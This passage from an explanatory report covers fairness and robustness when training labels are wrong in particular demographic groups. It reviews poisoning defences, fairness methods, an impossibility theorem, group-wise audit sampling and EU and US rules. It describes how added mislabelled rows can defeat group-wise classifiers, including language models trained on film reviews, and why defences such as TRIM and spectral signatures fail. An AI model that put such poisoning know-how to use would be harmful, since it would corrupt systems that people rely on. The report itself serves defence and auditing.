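Jagielski and colleagues show this failure in logistic regression, which doesn't treat groups separately. They made three groups of 20 points and added 30 mislabeled points to one of them. The model learned the wrong label for that group. TRIM then incorrectly classified the group's real points as the attack and removed them, which made the model worse.

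SEVER looks instead at each row's gradient, which measures how the row would change the model's weights. It finds the direction in which the gradients vary most and removes the rows with extreme values along it. It has a similar weakness. Once a model has learned a group's wrong labels, the mislabeled rows have small gradients and the correctly labeled ones have large gradients, so SEVER may remove the correct rows.

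Jagielski and colleagues tested both methods on their face photographs, using the small network and four of the most heavily damaged clusters at each poisoning rate. The table shows target damage in percentage points, averaged over the four clusters.

| Wrong rows per group member | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.0 | 2.3 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 19.0 | 13.8 | 9.3 |
| 2 | 33.0 | 12.3 | 17.5 |

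Both methods helped on average, but the results varied between clusters. With two wrong rows per member, TRIM reduced the damage in one cluster from 48 points to −2, so the model did slightly better there than before the attack. In another, the damage rose from 24 points to 26. A cluster has about 60 test photographs on average, so two points is roughly one photograph. TRIM's success in any cluster is surprising, because wrong rows outnumbered right ones two to one. The network shares its weights between clusters, so correctly labelled faces elsewhere probably kept it from fully learning the wrong label.

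These figures are also a best case, because the researchers gave both methods the exact number of poisoned rows. On film reviews, TRIM made no difference to the smaller language model and reduced the damage to the larger one by only about 8%.

Two other defences, built to find hidden triggers, did no better. Activation clustering looks for odd clusters in a network's internal representation of the data. It found every poisoned photograph, but it removed 25.7% of the training set, including so many good photographs that target damage fell only from 22.2 to 18.8 points. Spectral signatures removed 15% of the film reviews and caught 13.3% of the poisoned ones, about as many as random removal would catch.

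Another approach keeps every row but uses a loss function that limits the influence of labels that fit badly. In the Fault Lines benchmark, Jackson and colleagues tested Robust-GBDT, a boosting model with a noise-aware loss. When 30–40% of labels were wrong at random, it lost 1.1 points of accuracy and 4.0 points of AUC, compared with 1.5 and 5.2 for the ordinary boosting model CatBoost. This advantage is small and was measured on random errors.

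### Correcting for group differences

Fairness methods are designed to stop the model from treating groups differently, not to find wrong labels. Most of them rely on the recorded labels.

Reweighing gives each row a weight so that every group appears to have the same share of "yes" labels:

weight = share of all rows with this label ÷ share of the group's rows with this label

If the recorded shares are wrong, the weights are wrong too. For example, a bank has records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. For each sex, 330 of the 600 younger people and 40 of the 400 older people repaid their loans. A classifier that assigns the majority label to each combination of sex and age group predicts that younger people will repay and older people will not. Its true positive rate is 330/370, or 0.89, for both sexes.

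Now suppose the bank wrongly records 150 older women as having repaid. Of the 400 older women, 190 now have "yes" labels. That is still a minority, so an unweighted classifier makes the same predictions as before. But the recorded share of "yes" is now 52% for women and 37% for men. Reweighing therefore lowers the weight of women's "yes" rows to 0.86 and raises the weight of their "no" rows to 1.16. Among younger women, whose labels are all correct, the 330 "yes" rows now count as 282 and the 270 "no" rows count as 312. The reweighted classifier predicts "no" for every woman, and the equal opportunity gap rises from 0 to 0.89.

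Other methods build a group-blind representation, replacing the original features with new ones that keep as much useful information as possible without revealing group membership. *Learning Fair Representations* (LFR) is a well-known example. The mammogram experiments support this approach, because label errors did almost no harm when the network couldn't recognise the affected group. But many features in a table like Adult are related to both sex and income, so removing all trace of sex can also remove much of what predicts income. The new features also have to be learned from the same wrong labels.

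### The tests on Adult

Zhu and colleagues tested Reweighing, LFR and two methods that target data errors. Fair Sampler, meant for wrong labels, chooses which rows to train on. Fair Shift is meant for training data in which the relation between group and label differs from that in the data the model will be used on. They trained logistic regression on the Adult dataset after corrupting it with a 10% budget, using SAVAGE to find errors that would widen the equal opportunity gap.

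| Type of error | Measure | Plain training | Reweighing | LFR | Method for this error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label errors | F1 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 (Fair Sampler) |
| Label errors | Equal opportunity gap | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.06 (Fair Sampler) |
| Selection bias | F1 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.01 | 0.35 (Fair Shift) |
| Selection bias | Equal opportunity gap | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.01 | 0.13 (Fair Shift) |

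On uncorrupted data, plain training had an F1 of 0.555 and the other methods had at least 0.471. None of the other methods restored the performance lost to the errors, and plain training had the highest F1 under both types of error.

LFR had the smallest gap because its model was useless, like the COMPAS model that predicted "no" for almost everyone. About a quarter of the people in the data are high earners, and with an F1 of 0.01 the model could have found at most about 2% of them, so its true positive rates for men and women were both close to zero. Fair Sampler's gap also looks better than it should, though to a lesser degree, because a low true positive rate limits how large the gap can be. An equal opportunity gap is therefore informative only alongside the true positive rates.

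Reweighing more than doubled the gap under label errors. Zhu and colleagues don't report the pattern SAVAGE found, so it isn't clear whether the mechanism was the same as in the bank example. Reweighing is also designed to equalize the shares of "yes" predictions, which isn't the same as equalizing true positive rates when more men than women have high incomes. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the method is designed to do rather than from the errors.

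Fair Shift did best. Under selection bias, it reduced the gap by about 40% and lowered F1 by only 0.03. It assumes that the overall shares of each label and each group are still correct, and that only the relation between them has changed. Selection bias breaks this assumption, because deleting the records of high-earning women reduces the shares of both women and high earners. Zhu and colleagues call the violation in their experiment mild, so larger distortions might do more harm.

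They conclude that the resulting models perform too poorly to be of practical use. That is fair for the label-error results as they stand, but F1 depends on the cut-off for predicting "yes". If the errors mainly lowered everyone's scores, choosing a lower cut-off on correctly labelled data could recover some of the loss. They don't report AUC for these models, which would show how much. They also don't report the gaps on uncorrupted data, so it is unclear how much of the 0.22 gap was there from the start. The results come from one model on one dataset, for which they list only three features.

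### Fairness constraints and worst-group training

A fairness constraint limits how differently a model may treat two groups during training. Jackson and colleagues tested three ways of imposing one on a boosting model. All three penalize certain mistakes more heavily, but they set the penalties differently. FairEG adjusts them step by step, FairGS tries a grid of values, and FairRS tries random ones.

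When 30% of the labels in one group could flip, FairEG lost only 0.8% to 3.6% of its AUC, but its AUC on clean data was already about 24% below CatBoost's, so it had less room to fall. FairEG picks at random from several classifiers, and if the benchmark scored its yes-or-no answers instead of a probability, that alone would lower its AUC. With FairGS and a constraint on equalized odds, the equal opportunity gap rose by 169% and the equalized odds gap by 173%. FairRS did worst, with its equalized odds gap rising by more than 300% and its AUC falling by 4.6%. It often did worse than boosting with no constraint.

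Constraints on demographic parity, which requires equal shares of "yes" predictions in each group, were generally more stable than constraints on equalized odds, probably because only equalized odds has to be checked against labels. Wrong labels can therefore make equalized odds rule out a perfect model. Suppose 100 of 200 women are true "yes" cases, but the records list 50 of these as "no". A model that predicts every woman's true label appears to make 50 false positives among 150 "no" cases, a rate of 33%. If men's labels are correct, their rate is 0%, and the constraint rules out the model. A model that reproduces the wrong labels, and so misses half of the women it should find, satisfies the constraint exactly. Demographic parity avoids this problem, but it forces equal shares of "yes" predictions even where the true shares differ.

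Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) minimises the loss of whichever group the model currently fits worst. This makes sense when a group does badly because it is small, but if the cause is wrong labels, the method puts more weight on them. On the Unemployment data, Label Group DRO, a version that forms groups using the labels, started with an equal opportunity gap of 0.013 or less. Errors in one racial group raised its fairness gaps by about 0.9, close to the maximum possible. VREX, which penalises differences in loss between parts of the data, reached an equalized odds gap of 0.479 when the errors depended on both race and migration status.

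On the same data, Jackson and colleagues found that fairness constraints helped only when they applied to the attribute that the errors depended on. Otherwise the harm persisted in groups the constraint didn't cover, and the equalized odds gap for a racial minority rose by 40%. They report this for one dataset, but I would expect it, since a constraint that compares men with women doesn't limit differences between racial groups. To choose the right constraint, a developer has to know where the errors are, and even then a constraint based on labels may enforce the errors.

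### Why no algorithm can repair some groups

Sometimes the data doesn't contain the correct answer. In the theorem mentioned earlier, Jagielski and colleagues proved that adding at most n/k wrong rows to n rows from k groups can defeat any classifier that decides group by group, and that no purely algorithmic defence of the same kind can prevent it.

The attacker copies every row of the smallest group with the opposite label, which leaves the group with equal numbers of both. Had the opposite labels been the true ones, and had the attacker added the ones that are in fact true, the dataset would look exactly the same. Any rule that gives the right answer in one of these situations gives the wrong answer in the other. (Strictly, the copies produce a tie, and the attacker needs one more wrong row to win the vote. This matters only when every group has exactly n/k rows.)

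With 10,000 rows and 100 groups, 100 wrong rows are enough for the attack, or 101 if all the groups are the same size. The attack needs fewer wrong rows when the groups are unequal. Jagielski and colleagues give the example of 1,000 rows from five groups, where the smallest group makes up 1% of the population. The n/k limit is 200 rows, but 20 are enough in more than 99% of samples, because a sample of 1,000 people rarely includes more than 20 from that group.

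The theorem assumes that the groups don't overlap, that the classifier can identify each person's group, and that it gives everyone in a group the same yes-or-no label, based only on the labels in that group. Jagielski and colleagues cite earlier work showing that nearest-neighbour methods and some linear models with very many parameters behave like this, and suggesting that neural networks do too. In their own experiments, neural networks didn't fit the description perfectly, since no group's accuracy fell to zero even with two wrong rows per member. A model that also learns from similar people in other groups can sometimes resist the attack.

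The theorem also covers only methods that have no data beyond the corrupted table. If someone has carefully checked the labels of 20 of the group's members, a comparison with those 20 can tell the two situations apart and show which label is right. But the checked rows have to include the affected group, and a random sample of 200 rows from 10,000 would contain only about two members of a group of 100. Jagielski and colleagues therefore suggest a diverse, carefully labelled validation set, and point out that building one requires some idea of which groups are at risk.

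### Keeping the damage inside one group

A more modest aim is to stop errors in one group's data from harming people outside that group. *Multigroup Robustness* (Hu, Peale and Shen, 2024) formalizes this as a guarantee and gives an algorithm that achieves it.

Let p be the model trained on the original data and p′ the model trained on the corrupted data. For a group C, the guarantee is:

|average of (p(x) − p′(x)), counting people outside C as zero| ≤ (change in the number of "yes" labels in C + number of C's rows added or removed) / n + s

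Here n is the number of original rows and s is a small allowance. The limit must hold, with high probability, for every group on a list the developer supplies, and the groups may overlap. If nobody tampers with a group's rows, the first term on the right is zero, and the group's average prediction can change by at most the allowance, however bad the errors are elsewhere.

Ordinary training doesn't have this property. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that must predict either "yes" for everyone or "no" for everyone, trained on data with almost equal numbers of the two labels. A few flipped labels can change the prediction for the entire population. Training a separate model for each group would solve the problem for a few groups that don't overlap, but it becomes impractical with many groups, and each model couldn't learn from the other groups' data.

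Their algorithm instead adjusts a model after training. It finds a listed group whose average prediction differs from its average recorded label and shifts all of that group's predictions slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this until no listed group's difference, weighted by the group's share of the data, exceeds a tolerance t. Each adjustment reduces the model's squared error on the training data by at least t², so the process ends after at most 1/t² rounds. The resulting model is "multiaccurate", meaning it is right on average in every listed group. Because each group's own labels fix its average prediction, errors elsewhere can't move it far. Hu and colleagues also prove that any method with this kind of robustness has to be multiaccurate, unless it is trivial, such as a method that ignores the data.

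The result depends on which groups the developer lists. In the earlier credit-score example, wrong labels for 500 women over 60 moved a shared cut-off from 600 to 620, so the model also rejected 400 other applicants who would have repaid. Suppose the developer lists only "everyone except women over 60", 2,600 people in this group default, and t is 0.01. The algorithm raises its predictions for all 3,000 rejected people in the group from 0 to about 0.10, which brings the average close enough, but the 400 are still rejected. If the developer instead lists only the people in this group with credit scores of 600 to 620, the predictions for the 400 rise to 0.75 and they get their loans. The guarantee applies to a group's average prediction, so the model can still be wrong about individuals.

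It doesn't help the women either. Their recorded labels are wrong, and the algorithm makes the model match them.

The allowance s also limits the guarantee. The left side of the guarantee can never exceed the group's share of the population, so with an allowance of 0.05 the guarantee doesn't protect a group that makes up 5% or less. Small allowances require a lot of data. For 100 listed groups and t = 0.05, the theorem requires at least 425,000 rows, and with that many rows the allowance is still 0.2 if the corrupted dataset is the same size as the original.

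The method did better in experiments than these worst-case figures suggest. In census data on income, Hu and colleagues relabelled a growing share of low-earning white men as high earners. As that share grew, the average predictions of logistic regression and a small neural network became more biased for white women and Black people, whose labels were all correct. With the adjustment, the bias for these groups stayed close to zero and accuracy was about the same. The adjustment also worked when the researchers added mislabelled white men chosen to harm white women. Label sanitisation, which corrects labels that disagree with similar rows, did better than the unadjusted models at low error rates but worse than them at high ones, where the similar rows are often wrong too.

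### Equal calibration when the error rates are known

Correcting predictions for the mislabelled group itself requires information from outside the dataset. Zhang and colleagues show what correction is possible when the rate at which labels flip in each group is known.

Zhang and colleagues aim for equal calibration, which they call group sufficiency. It means that people with the same score are equally likely to be true "yes" cases, whatever their group. Biased labels make this hard to check. In the earlier hospital example, the records miss heart disease in 5% of the men and 20% of the women who have it. Suppose the records contain no other errors, and 30% of the men and 30% of the women with a certain score have a recorded diagnosis. The score looks fair, but about 32% of these men (30/0.95) and 38% of these women (30/0.80) are actually ill. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model with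 equal calibration on biased labels will have unequal calibration on the true labels, unless the distortions happen to cancel out. If the flip rates are the same in every group, equal calibration on the recorded labels carries over to the true ones.

Their method uses the flip rates to correct for the errors during training. Two small helper models estimate the true label, one from the main model's score alone and the other from the score and the person's group. If adding the group improves the estimate, the same score means different things for different groups. The method measures the improvement and adds it to the training loss as a penalty. The finished model doesn't need anyone's group as an input.

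The researchers tested this on eight datasets. In the experiments below, they added label errors to only one group and gave the method the true flip rates. The calibration gap is the average difference between a group's calibration and everyone's, measured on correct labels. "Forward" is a loss function that corrects for known flip rates, and GCE is a loss function that limits the influence of labels that fit badly.

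| Dataset and loss function | AUC / gap without the penalty | AUC / gap with the penalty | AUC / gap after training on correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, standard | 0.899 / 0.029 | 0.903 / 0.016 | 0.919 / 0.013 |
| Census income, Forward | 0.801 / 0.038 | 0.802 / 0.019 | 0.854 / 0.003 |
| Bar exam, standard | 0.581 / 0.108 | 0.708 / 0.072 | 0.838 / 0.018 |
| Bar exam, GCE | 0.462 / 0.099 | 0.257 / 0.050 | 0.838 / 0.018 |

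On Adult, the penalty removed most of the excess gap without lowering AUC. On the other two datasets, it moved results part of the way toward those of a model trained on correct labels. A model with this penalty had the smallest gap in seven of eight combinations of dataset and error type. On the bar exam data, however, the model with the smallest gap had an AUC of 0.257. It ranked candidates much worse than chance, so, as with LFR, the model with the best fairness score should not be used.

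The results in the table also depend on a correctly labelled validation set, which the researchers used to choose each model's settings. When they estimated the flip rates from the data, the penalty still generally reduced the gap, but it helped AUC less. The method assumes that the chance of a flip depends only on the person's group and true label. If errors affect women over 60 and the developer enters flip rates for all women, the correction will be too weak for the older women and too strong for the younger ones.

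Knowing the flip rates can make a group's labels usable even when most of them are wrong. If a bank knows that 62.5% of the labels for women over 60 are wrong, it can treat the less common label in each clear-cut bin as the right one. This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the corrupted table doesn't contain the flip rate. Zhang and colleagues note that estimating the rates from recorded labels is impossible in general without further assumptions, so a developer who wants reliable rates needs someone to check a sample of labels in each group.

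## How to audit training data for errors concentrated in groups

An auditor who looks only at overall scores can easily miss errors concentrated in one group, because even a complete failure in a small group barely changes overall accuracy.

Checking one attribute at a time isn't enough either. Suppose a model is correct for 90% of younger men and older women but only 70% of older men and younger women, and the four groups are the same size. Its accuracy is 80% for men, women, younger people and older people, so an auditor who checks sex and age separately will find no difference.

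Even an auditor who compares every group can reach the wrong conclusion if the test labels are wrong.

### When the test labels contain the same errors

Developers usually split one table into training and test rows, so a fault in the records affects both. Suppose a bank tests its models on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group repaid their loans. Of the women who repaid, 100 were over 60, and because of a confusing form, the bank recorded all of them as defaulters. One model has learned to copy the records, including these mistakes, while another predicts what really happened.

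| Model | Accuracy on recorded labels | Equalized odds gap on recorded labels | Accuracy on true labels | Equalized odds gap on true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the records | 100% | 0 | 95% | 0.20 |
| Predicts the truth | 95% | 0.17 | 100% | 0 |

On the bank's own test data, the first model has perfect accuracy and treats men and women equally. The second seems to approve 100 of the 600 women who defaulted and none of the men who did. An auditor who trusted these labels would choose the first model, which rejects every woman over 60.

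Researchers who add the errors themselves can avoid this problem by leaving the test data unchanged, as Ceccon and colleagues did, but a bank has no clean copy of its data to test on. Jackson and colleagues cite estimates that up to 10% of test labels are wrong even in widely used image collections.

*The Illusion of Fairness*, by Sariola, Button and colleagues, studied the effect using real hiring decisions from an earlier experiment. Researchers in that experiment sent about 40,000 invented résumés to more than 13,000 job openings in 11 American cities. The résumés for each job described comparable skills and experience but different ages. Employers called back 19% of the applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Since the age groups were equally qualified, fair employers should have called them back at equal rates.

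Before training a random forest to predict callbacks, the researchers applied a common fairness correction. They randomly deleted rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then treated the 16% of test applicants with the highest scores as predicted callbacks and compared the age groups' false positive rates. Measured against the employers' real decisions, the false positive rate was 3.1 percentage points higher for older applicants, so the model seemed to favour them.

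Next, they repaired the test labels by changing some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections and the same number of older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until the rates were equal. Against these labels, the false positive rate was 4.2 points higher for younger applicants, and 9.5 points higher with a small neural network. The published totals imply about 410 changes in each age group, or roughly 2% of all the labels.

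The direction of this result is plausible, but its size is doubtful. If the model's predictions stayed the same, that many label changes could move the gap by at most about 5.5 points, but the reported shift is 7.3 points. The choice of labels to change is also uncertain. It relied on a second random forest's estimates of how much being younger would have helped each applicant. Following the published steps would select the older applicants who would have benefited least from being younger, which is the opposite of the stated aim and may be a misprint. Both models were also poor at predicting callbacks, with AUCs below 0.6.

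Ordinary hiring records may be more misleading than these because age is related to other qualifications. To simulate this relationship, Sariola and colleagues removed résumés until 90% of the younger applicants and 10% of the older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers favoured. The neural network then appeared to favour older applicants by 11 points on the original labels and younger ones by 27 points on the repaired labels.

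### Start by counting the gaps

Missing values are a good place to begin an audit because counting them requires no outside evidence. The auditor should count them separately for each combination of group and label.

| Rows | Missing incomes | Share missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 borrowers | 400 | 4% |
| 5,000 who repaid | 295 | 5.9% |
| 1,000 women over 60 | 210 | 21% |
| 500 women over 60 who repaid | 200 | 40% |

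Among women over 60, income is missing less often for those who defaulted (only 10 of 500) than for those who did not. An imputer can turn this difference into a false pattern, as in the earlier home-ownership example. The difference is not visible in the overall rate of 4%, which looks harmless, or in the rate for all women over 60, which suggests a problem with the group as a whole.

The auditor should also repeat the count by branch, form, scanner and date, since accidental errors tend to cluster by these factors. The auditor should then ask the people who collected the data how the gaps arose, which the table alone can't show.

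When whole records are missing from a dataset, they leave no empty cells, so an auditor needs a second source to find them. A hospital can count the patients in its training data by age, sex and diagnosis, and compare those counts with its admissions register. A bank can compare its training data with its list of accounts.

### Re-check labels within each group

To find wrong labels, the auditor needs better evidence than the table provides, such as an original payment record, a follow-up test or the opinion of a second specialist who hasn't seen the first diagnosis. This evidence should not share the fault that produced the label. If a hospital's doctors tend to miss heart disease in women, one of them rereading a colleague's notes may just make the same mistake.

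When choosing rows to audit, it is better to draw a fixed number from each group than to take a uniform random sample. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a uniform random sample of 200 rows has a 13% chance (0.99²⁰⁰) of containing none of its members.

If a share e of a group's labels is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen labels include no errors is (1 − e)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a large group.

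| Share of labels that are wrong | Chance that 30 labels show no errors | Labels needed for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 299 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 50% | Almost zero | 5 |

Thirty labels are therefore more than enough to detect errors common enough to reverse a clear majority, but they can easily miss an error rate of 5%. They also give only a rough estimate of the error rate. If three of the 30 are wrong, the best estimate is 10%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 27%.

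The auditor should also sample the records under each label separately, because errors often run in one direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 women have heart disease, and a hospital has recorded 20 of them as healthy. Those 20 are 20% of the ill women but only about 2% of the 920 women recorded as healthy. An auditor who checks 30 of those 920 records has about an even chance of finding no errors, and would have to check about 130 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

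Other records can reduce this work. If some women labeled healthy later received prescriptions for heart drugs, the auditor can check their labels first. The error rate among these women will be higher than in the group as a whole, so the auditor still needs a random sample to estimate the group's overall rate.

The re-checked rows are also useful as test data with reliable labels. The developer should keep them out of training and use some of them to choose the cut-off for a "yes" prediction. In the mammogram experiments by Stanley and colleagues, wrong labels in the validation set harmed the largest group far more than wrong labels in the training set did.

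### Many groups, few people

Combining attributes quickly produces many groups. Two sexes, five age bands and six racial categories make 60 groups. Auditing 30 "yes" and 30 "no" labels in each would require 3,600 checks, or 600 hours at ten minutes per check. Some groups will have fewer than 30 people with a given label, in which case the auditor can check all of them.

Checking many groups also causes false alarms. Suppose 5% of the labels are wrong in every group, and an auditor checks 30 labels per group and flags any group with five or more errors. Each group has a 1.6% chance of being flagged, so 60 groups produce about one false alarm on average. If a group's error rate is 20%, this rule has a 74% chance of catching it. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%, the auditor would have to raise the threshold to seven errors, which would lower the chance of catching a group with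 a 20% error rate to 39%.

A second round of checks is a good compromise. The auditor first flags groups using the lower threshold, then checks a new sample of labels from each flagged group. Reusing the first sample would be a mistake, because a group flagged for its bad results usually looks worse in that sample than it really is.

Random variation also affects comparisons between models. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) trained a plain model and four alternatives, most of them fairness methods, on four prediction tasks using American census data. In 69.9% of the cases where an alternative narrowed the gap between races or between the sexes by at least one percentage point, the gap between groups defined by both race and sex widened, or accuracy in the worst-off of these groups fell.

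Much of this may be noise. Tomar ran the same comparison on pairs of plain models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices, including here which rows to train on. When the gap for race or sex narrowed between two such runs, the results for combined groups got worse in 55.0% of cases. An auditor who didn't know this baseline would blame the fairness methods for changes that also happen without them.

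One method, which sets a separate cut-off for each group to equalize their error rates, clearly exceeded the baseline. Results for combined groups got worse in 94.2% of the cases where it narrowed a gap. It also lowered accuracy by 13.3 points, both overall and in the worst-off group. The method had narrowed the gap largely by making predictions worse for everyone, but an auditor who looked only at the gap would have counted this as progress. Few developers would accept such a model, however. Only 1.7% of the cases where the gap narrowed came within one point of the plain model's accuracy. Among those, results for combined groups got worse in 61.7%, which is too close to the baseline to distinguish from it.

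### Stress-test what the checks could have missed

A sample can miss errors, and a stress test can show how much the missed errors would matter. Suppose an auditor checks 30 labels from a group of 1,000 women over 60 and finds no errors. An error rate of 9.5% would still produce this result 5% of the time, so the group could plausibly have as many as 95 wrong labels. The auditor can flip 95 of the group's labels in the training data, rerun the whole pipeline, and measure the results on re-checked test rows.

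To check whether concentration causes damage, the auditor can also flip 95 random labels across the whole dataset, first in either direction and then only in the same direction as the flips in the group. The auditor can then use a search method such as SAVAGE to look for a more harmful pattern of up to 95 errors.

If 95 wrong labels barely change the group's results, checking more of its labels is probably not worth the effort. If the group's true positive rate falls sharply, the auditor should check more labels, because the first sample can't rule out 95 errors and that many would do serious harm.

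Ceccon and colleagues propose a less expensive way to decide where to look first. Their Data Bias Profile is a set of measures for detecting underrepresentation, label bias and strong proxies for group membership. They call it a proof of concept, and it can't replace re-checking because it uses only the dataset itself.

The final report should give the uncertainty of each group's results. If the test data contain ten true "yes" cases from a group and the model finds eight of them, the true positive rate is 0.8, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.44 to 0.97. That interval is too wide to show whether the model does better or worse on this group than on one with a rate of 0.7. Its width depends more on the number of true "yes" cases than on the size of the group, so the auditor should report both numbers, along with how much the results vary when the developer retrains the model.

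### When demographic records are incomplete

Everything so far assumes that the auditor knows who belongs to each group. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) lists several reasons why the auditor may not know. Privacy law restricts the collection of some demographic data. Job applicants may leave out their gender for fear of discrimination, and health survey respondents may see no reason to give theirs.

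People with no recorded group may also differ from everyone else. If women over 60 often skip the question about their age, those who answer may not represent those who don't. An auditor should treat "unknown" as a group of its own and include it in the label checks and the counts of missing values.

Some auditors guess people's demographic groups from other features, such as where they live. Wang and colleagues warn that a weak proxy can make bias look larger or smaller than it is. Random mistakes in group membership shrink the measured gap, as described earlier, but mistakes related to the outcome can widen it. For example, if an auditor infers ethnicity from addresses and identifies mainly the poorest members of a minority, the minority's loan approval rate will look lower than it is.

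Tomar proposes nine things that every audit should report when demographic data are incomplete.

| Question | What the auditor should report |
|---|---|
| What did the audit compare? | Every method under consideration; the rule for choosing between them; any methods that gave identical predictions |
| How large does a difference have to be? | How much the results change when the auditor repeats the audit with complete records; the share of demographic records available; whether some groups are missing more records than others |
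| Who bears the cost? | Gaps between combined groups, such as Black women and white men; accuracy in the worst-off group; which group that is, and how often it changes between runs |

Tomar argues these take little effort to provide, since they require at most one more run and no new demographic data. But none of them concerns wrong outcome labels, so a developer could report all nine and still measure fairness against biased records.

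In Tomar's experiments, incomplete records affected the choice of method less than chance did. Hiding some or all race and sex records from the methods changed the method the audit recommended in 37.3% of comparisons. Repeating the audit with complete records but a different random seed changed the recommendation in 53.8%, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the repeat also used different rows. More importantly, Tomar hid the records only while training and applying the methods, and still used everyone's race and sex to measure the results, so the experiment doesn't show that an auditor can manage without demographic records for the test data.

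If those records don't exist, an auditor may still be able to calculate limits on the gap. Suppose a bank's model approves 90 of 100 applicants in one occupation. The bank doesn't know their ethnicity, but census data suggest that 20 of them belong to a minority. If the minority accounts for all ten rejections, its approval rate is 50%, compared with 100% for everyone else. If it accounts for none, its rate is 100%, compared with 87.5% for the others. The minority's approval rate could therefore be anywhere from 50 points lower to 12.5 points higher than everyone else's.

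*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) tested a more general version of this method in 25,000 simulations. The true difference in approval rates was always within the calculated limits, but the limits were 0.57 apart on average, which is often too wide to be useful. The midpoint may also be far from the truth. Averaging all the differences that fitted the data gave an estimate with almost no overall bias, but its error in individual simulations had a standard deviation of 0.15.

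The limits can sometimes settle the question. In an experiment on the Adult dataset, every possible ratio of women's rate of "yes" predictions to men's was below 0.8, and American regulators treat a ratio that low as a possible sign of discrimination. The method has been demonstrated only with three yes-or-no variables, and the number of calculations grows exponentially with the number of variables.

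Because the method compares predictions, errors in the test labels don't affect it. For the same reason, an auditor can't use it to determine whether a low approval rate comes from wrong labels, a real difference in repayment or something else.

### What the law requires

Two articles of the European Union's AI Act address these problems in "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. Article 10, on data, requires training, validation and test data to be "to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete" for their purpose (quoted in Davenport, 2025, *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*). An explanatory passage of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, extends this to labels. Developers must also examine their data for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance,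 according to the text on activeMind.legal.

Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and security. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, it requires resilience to errors and measures against attacks such as data poisoning.

Neither article specifically requires a test with errors concentrated in one group. A developer could use such a test as evidence that it looked for bias or tested robustness, but could also try to comply in other ways. Ceccon and colleagues complain that the rules don't define how developers should detect bias in practice.

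Technical standards could eventually be more specific. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026), European standards bodies have missed two deadlines for the standards on high-risk systems. They published one, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the others.

As of December 2026, neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank could therefore keep using an old model trained on faulty records without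 having to comply with either article.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so it doesn't oblige anyone to test for concentrated errors. New York City has a binding rule for hiring software. Tomar explains that employers must publish a bias audit comparing selection rates by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these, along with the number of people whose group is unknown. But the city lets auditors leave out any category with less than 2% of the data. In a pool of 10,000 applicants, an audit could exclude a group of 199 people, even if the software rejected them all.

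### Privacy, cost and realism

A dataset that links people's ethnicity to their debts or illnesses could do a lot of harm if it leaked. According to the National Law Review, the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026 that developers use such data to detect bias only when strictly necessary. The Digital Omnibus includes this condition, letting developers process sensitive data to find and correct bias only if no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

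An audit is still possible under these conditions. Age and sex aren't among the specially protected categories, so a bank checking its records on women over 60 needs to follow only the ordinary data protection rules. For ethnicity or health, a developer could collect the information for a re-checked sample instead of the whole dataset. However, the law forbids other parties to access the sensitive data, which could make it difficult to hire an outside auditor.

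Cost is a more serious obstacle for small organisations. It depends mainly on the number of groups, because an auditor learns about as much from 30 random labels in a group of a million people as in a group of 1,000. A bank that starts with ten groups and checks 30 labels of each kind in each group needs 600 checks, or 100 hours at ten minutes each. Most banks can afford this, but checking a diagnosis would cost far more if it required three specialists or a new scan. In that case, the auditor may have to start with the groups where the stress test shows the greatest potential harm.

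Developers may also object that a stress test can make a pipeline fail with errors that would never happen. This objection is fair if the test's budget is large and arbitrary, but less convincing if the budget comes from re-checked labels and the error pattern has a known cause. Jackson and colleagues, for example, based the conditions for their label errors on published research about groups such as poor people and veterans.

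It also takes little work to check whether a particular pattern of errors exists. Suppose the test shows that a pipeline would fail if the bank had recorded older women's repaid loans as defaults. Someone at the bank can then pull 30 default records for older women and compare them with the payment history.
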